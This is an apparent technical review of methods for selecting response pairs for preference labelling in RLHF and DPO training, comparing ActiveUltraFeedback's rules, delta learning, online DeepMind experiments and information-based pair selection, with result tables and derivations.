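The predicted scores give A a 57 percent chance of beating B and a 97 percent chance of beating D. Measured by *p*(1 − *p*), the label on A and B carries almost nine times as much information as the label on A and D. If DRTS and DeltaUCB work, it must be because of what a pair like A and D teaches the language model, since its label adds little to what the reward model already predicts.

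Melikidze and colleagues also tested MaxMinLCB, a third rule from the theory of sequential choice, which would pick A and B here too. Their other baselines don't use the ensemble. One draws two responses at random. In the UltraFeedback recipe, the judge evaluates four random responses, and the best is paired with one of the other three. In MaxMin, the judge evaluates all thirty, and the best is paired with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the responses of two Qwen models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and labels the larger model's response as preferred without using the judge.

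### Large gains for DPO, small ones for reward models

Melikidze and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They tested the DPO models on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how reliably they rank good responses above bad ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows gains over the starting model. That model averaged 0.506 across the first four tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

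| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, all four tests | DPO, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
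| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |

With DPO, both new rules gained more than two and a half times as much as random choice. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for a large part of this, because scores moved much more on it than on the other tests. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random choice.

DRTS and DeltaUCB also reduced the number of labels needed, counted in calls to a model judge, at least sixfold. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better DPO models than 60,000 random pairs. An oversized dataset can't explain this, as it could for some of the reductions in earlier experiments, because random pairs didn't reach the same level even with the whole prompt set.

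Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the results of training on the full original UltraFeedback dataset, roughly a third fewer pairs than it contains. This saving is relative to the original dataset, and random choice also did well on this task. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for a reward model than a clear difference in quality.

The headline numbers are probably a little too high. For each rule that uses the ensemble, Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings and kept the best one for DPO and the best one for reward models, judged by the same tests they report in the results. Random choice had no settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice that of random choice. The average reward-model gains fell to 0.277 for DRTS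 and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. These repeats may have used the settings tuned for DPO, which would explain part of the fall. A team using human annotators couldn't try 12 settings without buying many more labels.

Melikidze and colleagues' results on three more prompt sets, the largest with 272,000 prompts, support the same reading. On all three, DPO training gained at least twice as much with either new rule as with random choice. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the new rules usually scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than those trained on random pairs, but on the largest set DRTS did slightly worse than random choice.

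### Why looking for the best response didn't help

DTS and MaxMinLCB behaved as intended. The next table shows the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the responses in each dataset, sorted by the gap between them.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap | DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 4.85 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +0.023 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +0.016 |
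| UltraFeedback recipe | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +0.036 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +0.046 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +0.137 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.70 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +0.120 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +0.127 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +0.111 |

DTS found excellent responses and then compared them with other excellent responses. That is sensible for the problem it was built for, the dueling bandit. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, imagine a system that repeatedly shows a user two of *K* options and learns from the user's choice. They measure its performance by regret:

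$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\zeta^{*} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\zeta_{a_t} + \zeta_{b_t}\right)\right]$$

Here ζ is the share of the other options that an option beats, ζ\* is the highest such share, and *a* and *b* are the two options shown in round *t*. (The full definition takes an expected value, since the choices are partly random.) A round adds no regret only if both options are winners, so, as Wu and Liu write, a good algorithm "will eventually compare the winner against itself". The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes how DTS works towards this by dropping options that are unlikely to win. Low regret is a reasonable goal for a search engine, whose users see bad results while it learns. But when a team collects training data, showing an annotator a bad response does no harm, and comparing a response with itself would give DPO no training signal.

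The DPO loss shows why near-equal pairs are weak training data. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through a simplified model in which training adjusts a list of weights *v*, one for each feature of a response. With δ as the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, one training step on a pair changes the weights by

$$\Delta v = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v^\top\delta)\;\delta$$

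where η is the learning rate. At the start, *v* is zero and the σ term is one half for every pair, so only δ determines what the pair teaches. If both responses are excellent, δ consists mostly of differences in wording and layout. Over thousands of pairs, many of these steps point in conflicting directions and cancel out. If one response is good and the other is bad, δ also contains whatever separates good from bad, and those parts of the steps add up.

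The formula also helps explain why large gaps worked here but not in the 2026 retest of APL. APL selects pairs that the model in training already separates widely, and the σ term is small for the pairs it ranks correctly. DRTS and DeltaUCB use an outside reward model's scores, and the language model starts with no margin on the pairs they choose.

These results seem to contradict *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, in which DTS beat both random choice and infomax, a method similar to InfoMax. DTS needed only about a tenth as many labels to match what random choice achieved with 30,000. But that experiment used the labels only to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses written by an unchanged language model. To do that well, a reward model has to rank the top few responses correctly, and DTS collects labels on just those. Infomax did well early on and then fell behind,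 perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of responses that were clearly poor. RewardBench 2 tests a much wider range of responses. A reward model trained only on pairs of excellent responses has had little training in recognizing bad ones, which may be why DTS did worse than random choice there.

InfoMax picked mostly small models because the scores of small, old models are erratic. Large recent models almost always score high, so the ensemble predicts their scores with little uncertainty. As a result, even InfoMax's preferred responses averaged only 3.67. Its labels were about as useful as random ones for training a reward model, but they included few good responses for DPO training.

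### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

The idea of looking for large gaps comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by training on a pair of responses even if neither is better than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other. More exactly, they claim that for some natural preference pairs, training the model to imitate the preferred response would not help and might do harm, but preference training on the pair makes the model write better responses than the preferred one.

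Their simplest experiment counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |

None of the DPO training responses had more than three headings, but the model learned that more headings were better and turned nearly every word into one. The experiment supports the hypothesis but also shows a danger, since the pairs didn't indicate a limit on headings.

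Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected responses from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but bought no labels. They took every preferred response from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from the version with 1.5 billion. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original Tülu 3 data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the pairs from small models raised it to 63.4. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response higher in 80.5 percent of pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead of those based on model size, the average was 62.9, so buying labels for these pairs would not have improved overall performance.

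They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8, which makes it right about 80 percent of the time. The stronger teacher has α_c = 0.3 and is right 60 percent of the time, and the weaker has α_r = 0.1 and is right 53 percent of the time. Training moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. It helps if

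$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.09. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap would typically be about 0.03 in either direction, so two poor teachers can improve a much better student. However, real language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, so their errors may overlap more than the theorem needs.

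The quality of the preferred response still matters. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap between the two responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairs whose preferred response came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than expected from their gap. Training on pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter model's response was preferred to that of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made the student worse. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO made both less likely, so Geng and colleagues suspect the student was unlearning good behavior.

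*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing that DPO has no explicit signal to make excellent responses more likely if the comparisons don't contain any, however well training minimizes the loss. But the headings experiment shows that a model can extend a trend beyond its training examples. This probably works better for qualities that vary by degree, such as detail or clarity, than for knowledge that neither response contains.

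### Doing without the judge

DeltaQwen applies this recipe inside ActiveUltraFeedback. With DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts, it gained 0.137 without any labels, compared with 0.127 for DRTS. That lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, and DRTS is slightly ahead when that test is excluded. DeltaQwen also beat DRTS on the other three prompt sets. A team that only wants to run DPO on ordinary prompts therefore has little reason to pay for labels or run thirty models, since two Qwen models do about as well.

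For reward models, DeltaQwen gained only 0.100, much less than random choice did. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety. If the preferred response always comes from one model and the rejected one from another, a reward model can learn to recognize the two models' styles instead of judging quality, which won't help it rank responses from other models.

DeltaQwen also lost its lead under two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. IPO trains a model for a high win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO scores a response by its average probability per token, without a reference model. The table shows the mean gain on the four tests.

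| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |

DeltaQwen gains at least as much with SimPO as with DPO, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that their recipe also works with SimPO. DeltaQwen fell behind because random choice improved so much.

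That improvement also weakens the case for DRTS and DeltaUCB. With SimPO, DRTS's lead over random choice shrinks to 0.015, the same as the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO beat DRTS pairs with DPO, so a team could gain more by changing the training method than by changing how it selects pairs. The ranking again depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS with DPO has the highest average in the table.

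Selection may still reduce the number of labels needed with IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues report that random choice reached its high scores only with large datasets, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best results with far fewer pairs. A team with 5,000 labels might therefore benefit from selection under any of the three methods, even if a team with 60,000 would not.

### Whether the widest gap is best

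In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether to pair the best response with the worst, which gives the largest gap. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model in training, scored them with a reward model and marked seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points and compared win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

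For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the maximum with the minimum gave a win rate of 43.1 percent. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean instead raised it to 48.1. A repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows how the choice of rejected response matters when the preferred one is always the best:

| Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
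| One standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| Mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 |

Anything from the mean to two standard deviations below it works about equally well, and results get worse outside that range in either direction. Too small a gap hurts more than too large a one, since the narrowest gap in the table led to a loss of about 20 points.

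Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result of using the lowest-scoring response to overfitting. Pairing it with the highest-scoring response gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The win rate rose from 45.2 percent with five samples per prompt to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. The width of the gap between the two scores can't be the whole explanation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 400 lies about three standard deviations below the mean, and choosing a response two standard deviations below it instead would narrow the gap by only about a sixth. The lowest-scoring of 400 responses is probably abnormal, such as a text that breaks off or one that the reward model has misjudged, and a model learns little of general use by avoiding it.

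Their practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of five as the rejected one. Results improved steadily for every model up to about 100 samples per prompt. The recipe doesn't reduce the amount of scoring, though, because the reward model has to score every sample.

The problem with the minimum doesn't clearly show up in ActiveUltraFeedback. MaxMin, which takes the best and worst of thirty, gained 0.111 on the UltraFeedback prompts, about the same as the five-run average for DRTS, and it did better than DRTS on the other three prompt sets. The worst response there usually comes from a very small model and may be bad in ordinary ways that are worth learning to avoid. In neither experiment was there much to gain from pushing the gap to its maximum, and MaxMin needs the judge to score 15 times as many responses as DRTS. (All of this concerns DPO.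 The argument for labeling near-ties, which is about training a reward model, is a separate matter.)

### What the pipeline still needs

Nobody has tested these rules with human annotators. People should judge pairs with a large gap faster and agree on them more often, so the labels might be cheaper and cleaner than in most preference data. But if the outcome is that easy to predict, a team may not need to buy the label. A useful baseline would let the ensemble both choose the pair and label it. Melikidze and colleagues tried something related in early experiments, replacing the judge's scores with those of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. That model scores higher than the judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 against 0.744), but the language models trained on its labels were significantly worse, so the source of the labels evidently matters in ways this benchmark doesn't measure.

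Generation remains expensive. To train on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the pipeline has to generate 150,000 to 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000. Melikidze and colleagues tested whether DRTS could manage with fewer models:

| Models in the pool | DPO gain, all four tests |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

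Using ten models kept about four fifths of the gain with a third of the responses, but those ten include the largest and most expensive models. Using only the 15 largest models gave almost no gain, presumably because even their worst responses were good.

This suggests that much of the benefit comes from pairing a strong model with a weak one, which a team can do without an ensemble. For each prompt, it could pick one of the five largest models and one of the five smallest at random, generate a response from each and buy one label. Such pairs would have large gaps like DeltaQwen's but much more variety, which might also make them suitable for training reward models. Melikidze and colleagues did not test this baseline, so we don't know how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. Their project page lists, as a next step, choosing which models to query before generating any responses.

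## Choosing pairs during live training: Google DeepMind's experiment and the case for near-ties

ActiveUltraFeedback completes its dataset before anyone trains a language model on it. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead updated their language model after every 64 labels, so the annotator always compared responses from the latest version. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both a rule for choosing pairs and several changes to the training. The paper projects a thousandfold saving for larger budgets.

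### One pass through the loop

The language model was a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters, which had already trained on example answers. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, math, science and other subjects. For each batch of 64 prompts, the loop has five steps:

1. The current model writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It samples every token from its five most likely choices, which keeps the responses varied.
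2. A reward model with 100 ensemble members predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs. The selection rule picks the pair on which the members' predicted win probabilities have the highest variance.
3. The simulated annotator labels that pair.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
5. The language model trains on the reward model's predictions.

The ensemble members are small networks on top of one shared model, a design called an epistemic neural network that ActiveUltraFeedback also uses. They add less than 5 percent to the shared model's parameters.

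In step 5, the language model trains on the labelled pair and on a pair made up of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then writes sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on the two best and two worst, without labels. The annotator has therefore seen only a quarter of the pairs that train the language model. DPO trains on the labelled pairs themselves, so in ActiveUltraFeedback the same pair had to suit both the reward model and the language model. Here the annotator can judge whichever pair is most useful to the reward model, while the language model learns mostly from pairs whose scores are far apart. This may be why choosing uncertain pairs worked here, although InfoMax, a similar rule, produced poor DPO data in ActiveUltraFeedback.

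For each response *Y* in a pair with *Y*′, the training signal is

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the reward model's probability that *Y* wins. A positive signal makes *Y* more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If *p* is 0.8 and ε is zero, the better response gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant ε an affirmative nudge. With an illustrative value of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25.

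Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that making a response less likely shifts probability to other text that the reward model has never scored, and the nudge counteracts this by slightly favoring text the model has written.

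The loop generates 32 responses per label, half of them for the unlabelled prompts, which comes to 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The conventional method generated about four per label, two for the annotator and two for training the language model, or about 800,000 for its 200,000 labels. So where the two methods match, the new one uses fewer labels without generating more text.

Human annotators would have to keep pace with the training. If 64 people worked in parallel and took five minutes per comparison, 20,000 labels would take about 26 hours, plus the time to update the models between batches.

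### What the tenfold saving includes

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, which differ as follows:

| | Who writes the responses | Pair the annotator sees | Pairs that train the language model | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Random | No |
| Periodic | Model retrained every 25,600 labels | Random | Random | No |
| Online | Current model | Random two of sixteen | Labelled pair, plus best and worst | Yes |
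| Information-directed | Current model | Highest variance among sixteen | Labelled pair, plus best and worst | Yes |

The tenfold figure compares the first row with the last, so it includes every change in the table. Only the step from the third row to the fourth isolates pair choice. That step is close to a fair random baseline, because both methods use the same source of responses, the same annotator and nearly the same training. (The reward models differ slightly in their final layers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger version did not help the other methods.)

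The information-directed method did best, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and pair choice each bring enormous gains. However, they show these gains only as curves of win rate against labels. They don't state how many labels the online method needed with random pairs to match the offline result, so it's unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from each cause. Attributing the whole saving to pair choice would overestimate its benefit.

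The table also shows that the online method adds the nudge and trains on the best and worst of sixteen responses, as well as changing the timing of updates. The periodic method isolates the benefit of fresher responses, but it first retrains its model after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to the offline method.

Asghari and colleagues also tried removing the reward model and updating the language model directly from the labels, as online versions of DPO do. The best version they could find did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

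Gleave and Irving tested a similar variance rule, which did no better than random choice. Several differences could explain the better result in this experiment. Each ensemble member includes a fixed random network, which helps keep the members' predictions from converging. The rule picks one of 120 pairs instead of one of 16. Every prompt is also different, so the rule can't fill a batch with near-copies, as BALD did on Reddit posts. Asghari and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

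### The thousandfold projection

To estimate the saving at larger budgets, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same formula to the offline and information-directed curves, where *n* is the number of labels and *w* the win rate against the starting model:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant *a* is the number of labels at which the win rate is one half, and *b* sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If *b* were 0.5, four times as many labels would halve the losses.

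The projected saving is the horizontal distance between the curves. For a given win rate, it is the number of labels the offline method needs divided by the number the new method needs. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$\text{saving} \;\propto\; n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1}$$

so the saving keeps growing as long as the new method has the larger *b*. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million requires *b* to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

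Under the projection, a million labels would do as well as a billion labels used in offline training. These figures are five times and 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiment.

The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a win rate of 100 percent. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, and it is 50 percent when the two responses are identical. If the two models gave the same answer to 5 percent of the prompts, the win rate could never exceed 97.5 percent. Both curves would then flatten in a way the formula doesn't allow for, and the distance between them could end up much smaller or larger. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving depends on the shape of a curve far beyond the data.

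### How much information one label adds

An example in the paper shows which kind of pair the variance rule selects. The prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a label would record which of two different answers is better. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label there would add almost no information because both responses give the same answer.

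Fisher information, the product of two factors that Liu and colleagues give for a single comparison, measures this difference. Suppose that the reward depends on one feature with unknown weight θ, and that two responses differ by *z* in that feature. Under Bradley-Terry, response A wins with probability *p* = σ(θ*z*). Let *y* be 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The slope of the label's log-likelihood, which shows how strongly the label pulls the estimate of θ up or down, is

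$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(y) = (y - p)\,z$$

The slope averages zero at the true θ. Its variance is the Fisher information:

$$I = p(1-p)\,z^2$$

Information adds up over labels, and with many labels the standard error of the estimated weight is about one divided by the square root of the total information. In the table, *z* stays at 1 while other, known features change the odds.

| Chance that A wins | Reward difference | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
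|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 2,105 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

One label on an even pair gives about as much information as five labels on a pair where the annotator has a 95 percent chance of preferring one response, or 25 labels where the chance is 99 percent. But if the two responses are identical, *z* is zero and the label gives no information, even though *p* is 0.5. The slope is zero whichever response the annotator picks, so the label can't change the estimate.

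One factor often falls as the other rises, because responses that differ more also tend to differ more in reward. With a single feature and θ = 1, the reward difference equals *z*. The information is then 0.06 at *z* = 0.5 and 0.20 at *z* = 1, peaks at 0.44 when *z* is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at *z* = 5. At the peak, the better response wins 92 percent of the time, so the most informative pair is far from a tie. A near-tie is most informative when the responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out, for example when one is more accurate and the other is easier to read.

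With several features, *z* is a list of numbers and the information becomes a matrix. A common way to choose pairs is D-optimal design, which makes the determinant of that matrix as large as possible and so shrinks the overall range of weights that fit the data. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the gain from one more pair as

$$\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top \Sigma\, z\big)$$

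where Σ is the inverse of the information collected so far, including a starting term. The part *z*ᵀΣ*z* is the square of APO's uncertainty if APO keeps its *p*(1 − *p*) weights.

Suppose again that responses can differ in length or in politeness, and that the starting term is 1 for each. The first label on an evenly matched length pair gains log(1.25), or 0.22, while a label on a politeness pair where one response has a 95 percent chance of being preferred gains only 0.05. But each length label reduces the gain from the next one. After 18 of them, labeling the politeness pair gains more, but a rule that looked only for near-ties would keep selecting length pairs.

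### Near-ties, moderate gaps and small margins

Zhao and Jun want a reward model to order every pair in a pool correctly. For each pair, they compute an estimated reward margin and a confidence interval around it. Once the whole interval is above or below zero, the order is settled with high confidence and further labels are unnecessary. Their practical rule therefore labels the pair with the highest value of

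$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$$

where *D*(*z*) is half the width of the interval and the second term is the size of the estimated margin. Three invented pairs show how this differs from other rules:

| | Estimated margin | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Pair B | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pair C | 0.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 | 0.8 |

APO would label pair A because it has the widest interval, although its order is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would label pair B, which has the smallest margin. Zhao and Jun's rule would label pair C, whose order has the most uncertainty left to remove.

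They prove that this can save many labels. Their example has *d* independent pairs, all with a margin of 1 except one, which has a small margin ε. A rule based only on interval width labels all the pairs about equally often and needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But half of the 200 go to a pair on which people pick the better response only 52.5 percent of the time, so getting that pair wrong would hardly affect the quality of a language model's answers.

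In their main experiment, they used recorded human labels from Anthropic-HH to train a linear reward model on features from an unchanged Gemma 2 model. They chose pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately when their rule chose the pairs than with random choice, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal design or a rule that decides on each pair in turn. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

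Zhao and Jun also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the picks from Zhao and Jun's rule higher on average than those from every other rule, although some differences were within the margin of error.

In a simulation, uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other rule. Forty of the 100 pairs had tiny margins and differed along nearly the same direction. Uncertainty sampling spent most of its labels on them and learned little about the rest. (The simulation tested a more elaborate version of Zhao and Jun's method, which plans each batch of labels as a whole.)

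In *Reviving The Classics*, the preprint of *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a small neural network. Their rule favors pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict and which differ in directions that earlier choices have not covered. They compare a predictable pair to a game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player's ability.

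Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing pairs, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B to the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from Anthropic-HH. Existing reward models provided the labels. In each round, they used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. They then checked how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, ahead of random choice, the smallest predicted margins and the largest predicted margins. Smaller batches helped, probably because the features and predictions were more up to date.

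Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This made most rules more efficient, and choosing by smallest margin improved the most. That fits the formula, since responses to different prompts usually differ a lot even when their rewards are close. But people may find such comparisons odd, and they were tested only with reward models as annotators.

Both approaches balance uncertainty about the outcome against coverage, so they are more alike than their descriptions suggest. It is unclear which balance is better. Zhao and Jun's rule beat D-optimal design in their own tests, but that baseline may or may not be the rule that Shen and colleagues recommend. Zhao and Jun describe the baseline as ignoring the labels, but their formula for it uses predictions fitted to the labels.

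Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested DPO on pairs with small and large margins, measured by the implicit rewards of the model in training. They first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. The reward model PairRM labelled either the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin or a random pair.

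Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and choosing those with the largest gave the lowest, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the answers. The order was the same when Yang and colleagues kept one random pair per prompt and ranked those pairs across the whole dataset. When they selected pairs from the smallest margin up, performance fell as they raised the number of labels from 15,000 to 20,000, which added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins.

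They then ran three rounds with 5,000 labels each. Choosing pairs at random brought moderate gains in the first one or two rounds, but then the model got worse. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins kept improving it. Using more of the label budget in early rounds worked better than using more in late ones. The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were 13.5 percent when the budget shrank over the rounds, 13.1 percent when it stayed constant and 12.1 percent when it grew.

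APL does the opposite and selects the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Yang and colleagues suggest that APL's rule suits a very small label budget and a model that has not yet had preference training, whereas their own model had already trained on thousands of labels. The result supports the explanation given earlier for APL's failure in the 2026 retest, where the label budget was also large.

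This result need not conflict with ActiveUltraFeedback's good DPO results from wide gaps, since those were gaps in an outside reward model's scores. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a small margin means only that the language model has not learned to favor either response. The model's margins were a poor guide to what the annotator, PairRM, would choose, since the two agreed on 55 percent of the smallest-margin pairs and 63 percent of the largest. Many of the small-margin pairs may have been easy for PairRM. The best pair for DPO may therefore be one that is clear to a good judge but not to the model in training. A direct test would need to sort the same pairs by both the outside reward model's score gap and the training model's margin.

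None of these papers states how many labels its rule saves over random choice. They report better results for the same number of labels, mostly as curves:

| | What the rule looks for | What the labels train | Annotator | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Intervals that extend furthest across zero | Linear reward model | Recorded human choices | More accurate |
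| Shen and colleagues | Unpredictable outcomes in new directions | Small neural reward model | Reward models | Better ranking |
| Yang and colleagues | Small margins in the model's own implicit reward | Language model, with DPO | PairRM | Higher win rate |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement among ensemble members | Reward model, which then trains the language model | Gemini-based simulator | Higher win rate |

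### Uncertain in the wrong place

A label can also be informative about a difference that doesn't matter. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this can happen under three published methods, VPO, XPO and SELM. All three rely on optimism: they treat an uncertain response as if it were about as good as the data allow. Optimism works well when trying an option reveals its reward, but a preference label reveals only which of two responses is better, so the choice of comparison response matters.

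Their first example has one prompt and three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. VPO draws both responses for each comparison from the current model. At the start, all three responses are equally likely, so the first comparison leaves out the good one with probability 4/9. The labels then show only how the two bad responses compare. They don't rule out that either is much better than the good response, and VPO optimistically assumes that at least one is. The updated model therefore almost always gives a bad response, and the next comparison is again between those two.

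With rewards limited to between 0 and 1 and a drift penalty β of 0.1, the model's probability of writing the good response falls to about 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan prove that there is at least a 16 percent chance that the model stays far from the best policy for about 11,000 rounds. The two bad responses are exactly tied, so *p*(1 − *p*) is at its maximum throughout. Each label adds information about the difference between the two bad responses, but improving the model requires information about how they compare with the good one.

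Li and Yan's second example shows how an obvious fix, comparing each new response with one from the fixed reference model, can fail. They interpret XPO and SELM as working this way. In the example, the reference model nearly always writes a terrible response, and two much better responses have rewards that differ by 2. Both beat the terrible response almost every time, so the labels don't show which of them is better. The guaranteed loss is small, at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, but it can last for a long time.

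Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the current model and one from the version before it, and measuring optimism relative to the current model. As the model improves, so does the response that each new one has to beat. They prove that the total loss over *T* rounds then grows no faster than

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the number of responses and the range of rewards. For β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52. Earlier guarantees had an exponent of 0.5, but their other factors could grow exponentially as β shrank.

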